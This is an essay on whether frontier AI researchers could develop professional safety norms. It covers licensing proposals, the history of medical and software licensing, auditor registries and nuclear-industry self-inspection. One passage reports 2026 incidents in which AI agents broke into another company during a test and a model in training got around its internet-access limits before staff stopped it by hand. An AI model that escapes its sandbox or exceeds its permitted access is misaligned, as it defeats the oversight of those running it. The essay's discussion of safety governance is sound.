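# Professional Institutions and Safety Norms among Frontier AI Researchers

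## What a profession is and how its norms take hold

A profession is an occupation that claims special knowledge, controls entry to some degree and sets standards of conduct for its members. Medicine and law are the usual examples. Engineers, nurses and teachers also call their occupations professions, though they control less of their own work. Over the past two centuries, several occupations, some of them not quite professions, have come to hold their members to standards of honesty and care that require them to give up money, speed or promotion. For example, a doctor turns down a fee for a useless treatment, an engineer refuses to sign a drawing, and an official passes over a friend when filling a post.

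Whether something similar could happen among frontier AI researchers is an open question in AI safety. These are the scientists and engineers, usually employed by a company, who design, train or test AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Their mistakes could hurt people who never hired them, and outsiders can seldom check their work. Doctors and bridge engineers were once in roughly the same position. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what one thinks a profession is, which sociologists have debated since the 1930s.

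### Five accounts of a profession

*The Professions and Social Structure* (Parsons, 1939) argues that professionals and businessmen behave differently because their institutions reward different conduct. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons was rejecting the common explanation of the 1930s, that businessmen looked after themselves while professionals looked after their clients. A doctor may not advertise and must treat patients who might not pay, but Parsons held that he wants what the businessman wants, which is to do the job well and have others in his field recognise it. "Doctors are not altruists," Parsons wrote. He added that when poor or disapproved work starts to earn recognition, ordinary people begin to break the rules on a large scale. This is encouraging for reformers, because it emphasises changing rewards rather than finding better people. However, Parsons gave little evidence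 for his account and mentioned comparative research that he had no room to report.

Harold Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, studied the history of eighteen occupations to see how an occupation becomes a profession, and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full time, a training school opens, practitioners found an association, the association campaigns for a legal licence, and a formal code of ethics comes last. Not every occupation followed this order, and Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, attributed the deviations to power struggles. His main conclusion was that very few occupations would ever reach the authority of the established professions. Despite this, leaders of professional associations who read the article asked him how to achieve professional status, though he says he resisted the invitation to advise them.

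Magali Sarfatti Larson gave a less flattering account in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), which covered only England and the United States. She argued that reformers tied certified education to a protected place in the market. Recruits would not have accepted the harder training without some protection from competitors afterward, and the reformers needed the state to guarantee it. Four decades later, in *Professions Today*, Larson conceded that she had written as if each profession were a single actor from the start, when somebody had to build that unity. She stood by the link between credentials and market position.

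Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that the study of professions should focus on the borders between occupations. Each occupation claims the right to do certain work and defends that claim against its neighbours. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) notes that he gave a lot of attention to the struggle between social workers and psychiatrists. Abstract knowledge secures such a claim because applying it takes judgement. The claim weakens once a task becomes routine enough to write out in advance. Desmond argues in *Professionalism in Science* that physicians would cease to be professionals if diagnosis ever stopped needing individual judgement. Larson doubts that knowledge of any kind was ever enough without a favourable market.

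Eliot Freidson asked who decides what work people do. In a market the customer decides, in a bureaucracy the manager, and in a profession the practitioners themselves. His case for professional self-regulation, made in a 2001 book, applies only where the work rests on formal knowledge that takes great effort to acquire, so that neither customers nor managers can judge it properly. Because practitioners could use this freedom to enrich themselves, they are also expected to hold to an ideal of service. Larson thinks Freidson separated professions from bureaucracies too sharply, an objection that matters a good deal for AI, because many professionals now work inside large organisations.

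### Norms, codes and private beliefs

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect one another to follow. Members who break it lose standing, work or membership. A safety norm is a professional norm that requires members to prevent, report or refuse work that risks serious harm to others. The people it protects may have no dealings with the professional, whereas much of traditional professional ethics concerns clients, who have at least chosen their doctor or lawyer.

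A group has a norm when members who break a rule can expect the others to hold it against them. A norm differs from a code, which is a written statement of how members ought to behave, and from a belief that members hold privately. Take a rule that anyone who finds a dangerous fault in a product must report it, even in the week before launch. A team has this norm if a tester who hid a fault would find that colleagues no longer wanted to work with her, even if the rule is unwritten and half the team thinks it excessive. A company that prints the rule in its handbook has only a code if the staff neither believe in it nor follow it. At a company with no handbook, every tester may privately think that faults should be reported, but if they all stay quiet because each supposes the others would find him a nuisance, they share a belief without having a norm.

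Codes also serve several purposes at once. Wilensky, quoted by Desmond, listed among them keeping out the unqualified and unscrupulous, reducing competition between members, and protecting clients. Reducing competition mainly benefits the members. Whether a code changes anyone's behavior is a separate question that requires evidence.

Desmond compared scientists' codes of conduct with those of physicians and lawyers, and argued that the scientists' codes should hold researchers accountable for incompetent work even when it is unintentional. Safety norms need to do the same, because a carelessly tested model can do as much damage as a dishonestly tested one.

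A norm also doesn't have to serve the public, or even the people who follow it. Larson began her research after meeting architects who were badly paid and could be laid off from one day to the next. When others tried to organise them, they said that it was "unprofessional" to unionise, and the attempt failed. University teachers likewise told colleagues who walked out during a student strike and daily police raids on their campus that doing so was unprofessional.

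### Four channels

Occupations come to hold norms through selection, socialisation, leadership and sanction, usually several of them at once.

Selection is the effect of who applies, whom employers hire and who stays. Trappenburg and Noordegraaf report in *Fighting the Enemy Within?* Wilensky's view that professions discourage mercenary students when they first apply, which would make the service ideal more than a pose. Critics reply that professionals are just as money-driven as everyone else. Selection continues after hiring and can weaken norms. If the people who object to careless work resign, those who remain will on average mind it less.

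Through socialisation, newcomers take on the habits and standards of the people they train and work with. Wilensky noted that part of any profession's knowledge is intuitive and comes from supervised practice and observation, and people presumably learn attitudes to risk the same way. The Dutch chemist Gerrit Jan Mulder (1802–1880) held that the main purpose of a university was to build character, with the professor as exemplar. Theunissen (2024), in *Virtues and vocation*, wants to update that idea so that students learn research integrity in the classroom. Mulder himself failed to stop Dutch reformers from turning professors into specialists. A laboratory can also pass on bad habits as efficiently as good ones, and Mulder complained that his rival Justus von Liebig was teaching students ambition and avarice along with chemistry.

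Leadership is the influence of senior people, who show which rules count by what they praise, fund and promote. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, worried about its misuse and helped to convene fellow researchers to put limits on it. The political philosopher Rob Reich tells this story in *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and he wants the most prominent AI scientists to speak out in the same way. Parsons saw a risk in relying on leaders, because people in any hierarchy tend to replace the duties of their office with loyalty to a superior who has treated them well. The superior may then ask for favours that the office never allowed.

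A sanction is a penalty that peers or the law impose for breaching a norm, and Reich's CRISPR story includes both kinds. Biomedical researchers adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos, but a few years later one researcher edited embryos anyway. The norm had not stopped him, but the reaction left little doubt that it existed. Other scientists ostracised him, professional meetings withdrew their invitations, journals would not publish him, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him.

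Established professions sanction their members more systematically. They claim that the public can trust them to deal with the rare member who works incompetently or unethically, and *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest* connects this claim to their control over credentials. Professions have traditionally sought exclusive control over the licences granted by the state, the certification of individuals by professional associations, and the accreditation of courses. Licensing laws bar people from doing certain work without a permit, so a doctor who loses the licence has to stop practising, while a member who loses only a voluntary certificate may lose standing and some customers.

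### Frontier AI research against the marks of a profession

Freidson gave five marks of an ideal profession. Frontier AI research does well on knowledge and badly on control.

| Freidson's mark | What frontier AI research has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract knowledge that takes discretion to apply | Theory from computer science and statistics, and much judgement in training and testing models | Official recognition as the knowledge of one occupation |
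| A division of labour that the occupation controls | Recognisable specialisms, such as testing models for dangerous abilities | Control over them, since employers define the jobs |
| A labour market closed to people without credentials | Many researchers with doctorates | A licence, or any credential that the law demands |
| Training that the occupation controls | University degrees and learning on the job | A common or compulsory course of training |
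| An ideal that puts good work above pay | Voluntary codes and company mission statements | A body that can bar an offender from the work |

AI researchers have some of the features of a profession. They meet at conferences, review one another's papers and build reputations that they keep when they change employers, so the peer recognition that Parsons described does influence them. But reviewers decide only what a journal or conference publishes, and a company can train and release a model without submitting a paper.

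Two large computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), have codes of ethics. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) mentions these codes among many rules of varying force. Either society can expel a member but cannot stop that person from working, because nobody needs to belong to a society to train a model. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines point out that, unlike doctors and lawyers, AI practitioners have no regulator overseeing them as individuals, though they may affect people's rights and health at least as much.

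In June 2022, Reich challenged people to name an AI scientist who had been cast out of respectable practice because of their model, and in his experience almost no one could. This was one observer's impression from before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about researchers' attitudes now. His other complaint, that a company's code of conduct applies only inside that company, has held up better. If a firm dismisses a researcher for breaking its code, nothing in that code prevents the researcher from doing the same work for a competitor.

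Most frontier AI researchers work for the few companies with the money and computing power to train frontier models. This probably limits their control as a profession more than the lack of a certificate does. The closest historical guide is Larson's comparison of medicine with engineering. Nineteenth-century engineers arguably had a better claim to scientific knowledge than doctors did, and demand for them far exceeded supply. They still failed to win the kind of control doctors had, because they sold their work to large and powerful employers, while doctors sold theirs to unorganised individual patients. Frontier AI researchers look much more like the engineers. Scarcity may get individual researchers very high salaries without giving the occupation any say over what companies build.

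Experts are often employees. *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) describes how research on the professions had already turned, over some fifteen years, towards the organisations in which experts work. Wilensky concluded that bureaucracy weakens the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy. In an AI company, that would mean researchers choose their own methods and run their own experiments, while managers decide whether a worrying test result delays the launch. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines judge that an individual software engineer who wants to expose unethical or illegal practice has very few options.

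Frontier AI researchers could still develop strong safety norms. Desmond points out that engineering, teaching and nursing do not readily show the collective autonomy of the traditional model either, and treats the marks of a profession as an ideal type that real occupations approach to different degrees. The concentration of researchers in a few companies may even help in one respect, since a norm that took hold there would reach most of the people who do this work.

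People take four positions on how to get there. Some would license AI researchers by law. Others would run AI companies like nuclear plants and airlines, where the aim is to build shared habits that put safety ahead of output. A third group would organise researchers inside the companies so that they can object together. Sceptics hold that codes and pledges fail without outside enforcement.

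## The case for licensing AI researchers

Supporters of licensing AI researchers focus on individual engineers rather than on companies or finished models. Engineers make many choices that customers and inspectors cannot easily detect later, and supporters want whoever makes those choices to be accountable for them. They also think a licence would protect researchers. Today, an employee who refuses to do careless work risks her job and can appeal only to her conscience, whereas a doctor can tell a hospital manager that an order would amount to malpractice.

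### Sharma's proposal

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma makes the most detailed case for licensing in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She wants a law against building commercial AI products without a licence. States license most American professions, but she prefers a federal body because AI products cross borders easily. Federal agencies already license pilots and nuclear reactor operators.

A board of engineers and members of the public would first decide who needs a licence. Sharma is sure that training a model counts as AI engineering, but she would let the board decide whether collecting the training data or testing the model also counts. The board could then change the definition later, much as nurse practitioners now do work once reserved for doctors. In an earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), she also let the licensing body choose the degrees, examinations and experience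 applicants would need. She wants AI degrees to include compulsory teaching on safety, security and ethics, which very few now do.

Research laboratories and open-source communities would need no licence, on the grounds that a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This exemption matters a great deal for frontier AI because, although anyone who trains a model for sale would presumably need a licence whatever their job title, a company could describe much of its work as research until shortly before a launch. A dangerous model can do harm before then, for instance if thieves copy it. Sharma is mainly concerned with bad products. She opens with the rush of AI tools for COVID-19, when reviewers tested 62 models for reading chest scans and found none fit for clinical use.

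The board and the professional associations would then write the standards. Sharma wants them to be as thorough as the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts developed over six years through literature reviews, field trials and public comment. She considers existing AI standards thin by comparison.

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. The board would investigate, hold a hearing in the more serious cases, and impose penalties ranging from extra training or a fine to loss of the licence. The engineer could appeal. People harmed by a system could also sue the engineer for malpractice. Courts would judge the engineer by "customary care", meaning what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, rather than by what a jury thought reasonable. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice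 insurance, which would give them a reason not to ask for risky shortcuts.

She also wants whoever gives final approval to answer for all of the work, so that members of a large team cannot blame one another. She cites as precedent a ruling on the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkways in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineer argued that each designer was responsible only for his own part. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and ruled that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for its entire structure.

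Sharma separates technical errors from ethical ones. A technical error makes a system less accurate, as when an engineer trains a model on house prices in Seattle and sells it for use in Oaxaca. An ethical error makes it less legitimate, as when an engineer trains a chatbot on posts from an extremist forum, or agrees to build a system that nobody should build. Some decisions have no technically correct answer. COMPAS, a program that American courts used in bail and sentencing, gave scores that predicted reoffending equally well for black and white defendants. But among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher risk score. Researchers showed that no design could treat both groups equally on both measures, so somebody had to choose between them.

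She expects examinations, written standards and discipline to work best against technical errors. For ethical errors, she relies more on changing the culture, with a formal profession turning many engineers' wish to do good into a shared expectation. Whether a worrying test result should delay a launch is largely an ethical question in her sense, so the part of her plan that matters most for frontier AI has the weakest evidence. She gives examples from medicine, law and architecture, but no measurement of how much licensing changed anyone's ethics.

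### The developer's dilemma

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, give a different reason for a licence. They argue that many developers already want to behave well but would suffer too much personally if they did. They define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals refrain because doing so would harm their own interests too much. In this case, society wants ethical development, the company wants profit and survival in its market, and the developer wants first to keep her job and then, as a member of society, to see AI developed ethically.

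They rank these interests without putting numbers on them, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose a company wants to release a model before its safety tests are finished and needs one researcher to sign off on it. The early release is worth 5 to the company and -100 to the public. A researcher values her job at 10 and a properly tested model at 2. If she refuses and a colleague signs instead, she loses her job and the company releases the model anyway. If everyone refuses, the company has to finish the tests and keeps its staff.

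| Researcher's choice | Every colleague refuses | At least one colleague would sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 12 (job and tested model) | 0 (neither) |
| Sign | 10 (job only) | 10 (job only) |

Refusing is the better choice for her only if she thinks there is more than an 83% chance that all her colleagues will refuse too (10 divided by 12). Suppose ten colleagues could replace her and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is then about 35%, so refusing is worth about 4.2 to her on average, while signing is worth 10. She therefore signs, even though nearly everyone in the office would rather not.

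Now suppose all eleven hold a licence, losing it is worth minus 30, and anyone who signs has a 20% chance of losing it. Signing is now worth 4, slightly less than refusing. Her colleagues face the same penalty, so they are more likely to refuse, which makes refusing safer for her. If the chance of losing the licence rose to 50%, signing would be worth minus 5, and she would be better off refusing even if she knew someone else would sign.

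Strümke and colleagues put more emphasis on all developers following the same code than on the penalty for breaking it. They expect an employer to stop looking for someone to replace a developer who refuses unethical work once it knows that every other developer would refuse too. They would therefore make the licence compulsory for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems, and have national organisations keep registers of members, as medical societies do. They also think companies would no longer have to choose between behaving ethically and keeping up with competitors, because no firm could hire people to do the unethical work.

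The arithmetic depends heavily on everyone who could sign being licensed. If the company has one unlicensed person who will sign, perhaps in an office abroad, a licensed researcher who refuses gets 0 again, and at a 20% risk of losing her licence she would sign. There was also little evidence in 2021 that developers face this choice. Strümke and colleagues mention developers who asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs, and the dismissals of well-known AI ethics researchers. They accept that nobody can run a controlled trial of professionalisation on whole societies, and that codes may matter less than they believe.

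### A British register

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), is Britain's professional body for computing. In 2024 it called for every technologist in a high-stakes role, particularly in AI, to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics, accountability and competence. Its *Living with AI and emerging technologies* cites the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. BCS also wants chief executives and boards to share the accountability, and protected channels for staff to report unethical orders.

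The paper draws on a survey that BCS sent to all its British members in August 2023. Of the 1,304 who answered, 81% thought it important for technologists to demonstrate their ethics through recognised professional standards, and 90% cared about the ethical reputation of organisations they might work for. Only 19% said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year, while 69% had not and 12% were unsure. BCS overstated this result when it added the unsure respondents to the 19% and claimed that about a third of members face such challenges each year.

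Of those who described their employer's response, 41% had received no support and 35% had received only informal support, such as a talk with a manager. Among those without support, 13% had faced threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their roles. These people faced the dilemma that Strümke and colleagues describe, but there cannot have been many of them. If only the members who reported a challenge answered the question, 13% is about thirteen people. BCS has around 70,000 members, and those who care about ethics were probably more likely to reply.

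The public seems to like the idea. In a YouGov poll of over 2,000 British adults, which BCS commissioned and published in 2025, 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a public register and follow an independent code. Three-quarters said they would trust a registered professional more. Half thought an independent body such as BCS should uphold the standards. BCS would gain members and influence from such a rule, and the question's comparison of IT professionals to doctors and lawyers probably encouraged people to agree. BCS asked the government to begin with its own technology staff and contractors, by making registration a condition of public sector roles. It has also called for "sanctions with teeth", according to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*.

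### How American doctors obtained their licence

Supporters of licensing cite medicine more than any other occupation. Sharma presents the history of American medicine as a recovery of public trust. In the middle of the nineteenth century, medical schools handed out degrees freely, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and patients brought an unprecedented number of malpractice suits. Doctors responded by campaigning for licences and raising the standard of their schools. This account is true but incomplete, because each step also helped some doctors at the expense of others.

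The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a code of ethics at its founding in 1847. The code required doctors to keep treating the sick during epidemics, even at the risk of their own lives. It also banned advertising and secret remedies, and forbade members to consult with anyone whose practice followed an "exclusive dogma", which chiefly meant homeopaths. This gave orthodox doctors a common set of duties and a reason to shun their main competitors, at a time when orthodox treatments such as heavy bleeding often did more harm than a homeopath's tiny doses. But the AMA had no power over non-members. Most states had repealed their licensing laws in the previous two decades, so a doctor expelled by a medical society could keep practising.

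States began to license doctors again in the 1870s and 1880s. West Virginia required doctors to hold a diploma from a medical college that the state board considered reputable, pass the board's examination, or prove ten years' practice in the state before March 1881. Frank Dent had practised only since 1876, and his diploma was from a college of "eclectic" medicine, a rival to mainstream medicine that favoured herbal remedies. The board rejected the diploma, Dent went on treating patients, and a court convicted and fined him. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. It held that a state may demand qualifications to protect the public from ignorance and fraud, so long as they suit the occupation and can be attained by reasonable study.

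The ruling gave state boards secure legal power to keep people out of medicine, a power the code of 1847 had never provided. Patients gained some protection from untrained practitioners, and the orthodox doctors who had lobbied for the West Virginia law gained a say over which of their rivals' diplomas counted.

A diploma was still a poor guarantee, because many schools lived on student fees and had an incentive to admit and pass anyone who paid. The AMA set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904 and began to inspect schools. It then encouraged the Carnegie Foundation to commission an independent study from Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical degree. Flexner visited 155 schools in the United States and Canada. His 1910 report described schools that had hardly any laboratories or access to hospital patients and ignored their own entrance requirements. He recommended that the United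 States keep only 31 schools.

The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1906, 131 in 1910 and 85 in 1920, so the closures had started before Flexner published his report. State boards had been demanding longer courses and proper laboratories, which schools dependent on fees could not afford. Flexner's report sped up the closures and helped direct large philanthropic gifts to the stronger universities. Students who got in received far more scientific training, and established doctors had fewer new competitors. But five of the seven medical schools for Black students closed, leaving only Howard and Meharry, and medical training became harder to reach for people without money.

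It's hard to say how much of the later improvement in medical care came from licensing, because bacteriology and better hospitals arrived in the same decades. But the code alone gave the profession little control. Doctors gained it once the state would punish unlicensed practice and boards could refuse graduates of bad schools. No large employers opposed them, whereas an AI licence would have to get past some of the richest companies in the world.

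### Objections to a licence for AI

Critics say AI has no agreed body of knowledge to examine people on. For this reason, the legal scholar Bryan Choi, whose work Sharma discusses, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt adds that AI lacks medicine's common aims. Sharma replies that standards start out crude and improve. A first set could require engineers to understand the statistics behind their models, check data for bias and have people attack a system before release to find its faults. She points out that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. The medical history supports her, since West Virginia was licensing doctors while they still disagreed about basic questions of treatment. But it also suggests that whoever controls the board will decide what counts as knowledge. AI researchers disagree deeply about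 which risks are serious, and a board could turn one side's view into a condition of employment.

Defining who belongs to the profession is also hard. People from several fields design AI systems, and some already answer to another professional body, while others have no accreditation. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, suggest in the Law Gazette that the law should go by what people do rather than by their titles or degrees, as British financial regulation does. Their definition covers anyone "who develops AI systems in the course of business", which includes salaried staff at non-profit companies. That would close the research loophole in Sharma's plan, but it would also cover a huge number of people who build harmless products. Licensing may be easier for frontier AI, because few companies can train frontier models. A law could require a licence only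 for work on models above a stated level of computing power or capability, though none of these proposals does so.

Economists have long complained that licensing keeps people out and raises prices without improving the work. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences are pretexts, but notes that even harsh critics make an exception for services whose quality customers cannot judge. To guard against capture by insiders, she proposes lay board members, closer government supervision and the use of antitrust laws, which the Supreme Court in 2015 allowed regulators to apply to state licensing boards. She also argues that licensing people favours competition more than licensing products does, because an engineer can take a licence to a new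 firm.

Sharma answers the concern that boards would be too strict better than the concern that they would be too lenient. She describes state medical boards as underfunded, understaffed and tolerant of poor care, and in the worked example above, refusing becomes a gamble again when punishment is unlikely. She suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. A board for frontier AI would also struggle to find experts who are both competent and independent, because the same few companies employ most of the people able to judge a researcher's work.

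Finally, the work can move abroad. A patient needs a doctor nearby, but a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Turner and Goodman think high standards would let Britain compete on quality, as its lawyers and accountants do. High standards might attract cautious customers, but they give a company racing to build the most capable model little reason to stay. A stronger reply would be to make the licence a condition of sale. American states generally require a locally licensed engineer to seal the drawings for a public building, wherever the designers work, and a government could likewise require a licensed researcher's approval for any frontier model sold in its market. This rule would still not cover a model that a foreign company kept for its own use.

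### The attempt to license software engineers

The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. In 1998 the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a discipline it would license. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, arguing that it was premature and would do little for the quality or reliability of software. In 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society that had been developing software engineering as a profession, because the committee had become too closely linked with licensing.

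Other states eventually followed Texas, and the national council of engineering boards introduced a software engineering examination in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, in a country with well over a million software developers. The council announced that it would drop the examination, and held the last one in April 2019.

The ACM's objection about knowledge was only partly right. Experts agreed on an examination, although that doesn't prove that passing it made anyone's software safer. The larger problem was that hardly anyone needed the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, so state law generally requires a licence only of those who offer engineering services directly to the public. Most software developers work for companies, and employers did not ask for the licence. Too few people took part to tell whether licensing would have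 raised prices or driven work abroad.

If a new law copied the usual American rules for engineers, including the exemption for employees, it would leave out nearly everyone who trains frontier models. The proposals by Sharma and by Strümke and colleagues avoid this by making the licence compulsory for employees, but their supporters would have to win a political fight that supporters of software licensing never won, and against richer opponents. The ACM's withdrawal also suggests that they can't count on support from professional societies. BCS is in favour, but it was already offering registration and chartered status.

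### Registers of auditors

No country had proposed to make AI development a licensed profession when Turner and Goodman wrote in late 2023. Since then, governments have instead begun to build a profession of people who check AI systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two such bills in September 2026. One, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The other, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the standards as the first of their kind in the country.

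The auditor registry in the July 2025 draft of AB 1405 has some features of a professional body. Auditors could enrol with a state agency, and the public could report an auditor's misconduct to it. The agency expected this to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis. This estimate is a useful guide to the cost of a register, even for a small occupation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analysis records that AI safety groups supported that bill and technology trade associations opposed it. A licence for researchers could face similar opposition.

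Britain is moving more slowly towards the same thing. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which means testing and certifying AI systems on behalf of others. The department plans to bring together professional bodies, companies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with professional certification or registration as a later step.

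Auditors are easier to license than researchers because their work is narrower and their clients want a credential that others will trust. But an auditor usually sees a model after other people have made most of the important decisions, and depends on those people for information. Neither California's registry nor the British roadmap covers the researchers who make those decisions.

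## The case for running AI companies like nuclear plants and airlines

A licence changes what an engineer risks by signing off a model, but it doesn't change the launch date, the size of the monitoring team, or who has the authority to stop a training run. Some critics of the AI companies therefore start with the organisation's safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether safety prevails when it conflicts with output. They take their methods mostly from nuclear power and aviation, where carelessness on one shift can kill hundreds of people.

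### Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Robinson was one of several employees who left a leading AI company in protest that year. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He isn't a programmer, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out, so he is a better witness to how the company ran its launches than to how the models work.

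Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds some. He told NPR that this had worked well for chatbots, in an interview carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). But he argues that the method "guarantees periodic failures", a phrase Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes from his essay, and that the failures get bigger as the systems get more capable.

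He gives two recent examples. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese account, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

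Mint reports two demands. The first is that AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes in the air, reactors from melting down or the financial system from collapsing. The second is that, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers should develop new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

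He uses "expertise" mainly to mean redundancy. In the NPR interview he described an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight is still safe because other checks catch the mistake. He wants government to expect such checks for AI. The Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he concluded he could not bring this about from inside the company because things moved too fast.

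OpenAI replied that it was working with more external evaluators and monitoring its models earlier in training. It said it did not let models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had paused some training after the incidents. But pausing after something has gone wrong is still trial and error in Robinson's sense, so the reply doesn't really answer his complaint.

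Joshua Achiam, who once led OpenAI's mission alignment team and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, has left the company, agreed with much of the critique. On the blog thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Achiam calling its core claim, that AI has not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, "substantial and correct". Achiam said that the old practices worked for the models of 2025, but that every organisation now has to raise its standards because the models have changed.

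Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was harsher. He regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment because it gave people an excuse to be sloppy. He wrote that companies should learn from experience only what they can't learn otherwise. Instead, he said, they were releasing products with flaws they already knew about, which let them ship faster but taught them nothing. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, everyone learned this through iterative deployment.

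There is some truth in roon's point, and it complicates Robinson's argument, because nuclear power and aviation also learned by trial and error. The two institutions that reformers most admire were each created after an accident that people should have prevented by learning from an earlier near miss. Robinson's best answer is that an irreversible loss of control over an AI system would do far more harm than any single meltdown, and might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

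### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never went out. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

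President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident blamed people and organisations more than equipment. By the end of 1979 the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, as Francisco Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

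The standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an industry that before 1979 had largely run its reactors like coal-fired power stations, fixing equipment when it broke. INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he brought in many veterans of the nuclear navy. They were used to written procedures, constant drills and bosses who wanted to hear about small faults. This is the closest precedent for Robinson's first demand, since the utilities imported a safety culture that another organisation had already built.

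INPO works mainly through plant evaluations. Roughly every two years, a team of around twenty people spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes INPO staff and peers, who are working operators, engineers and managers on loan from other companies. They watch shift changes, follow maintenance crews, test operators in a simulator and interview managers. Peers who have run a control room are hard to fool, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

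The team then discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the other utilities' chief executives, whose opinion a chief executive cares about most. Rees describes a closed session at the chief executives' annual conference in which INPO's president showed every company's rating by name. The executives at the top received congratulations, and those at the bottom had to tell the others what they were doing about their ratings. Parsons, who thought that professionals mainly want recognition from others in their field, would have expected this to work.

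A bad evaluation can also cost a utility money. Camacho notes that the utilities' own mutual insurer requires INPO membership, and that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

INPO's other main way of influencing plants is to accredit their training courses for operators and technicians. It does this through a board that includes people from outside the industry and can put a weak programme on probation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, accepts this accreditation as evidence that a plant meets the NRC's training rules. For some years the NRC had no binding rules on training and left it to the industry. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had asked for more than that, and the NRC issued a binding rule in 1993.

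The drawback for the public is secrecy. People who live near a plant can't find out how its peers rate it, and in 1992 the same court let the NRC refuse to give a campaign group INPO's reports on safety incidents, reasoning that companies would otherwise stop volunteering them.

### How much INPO achieved

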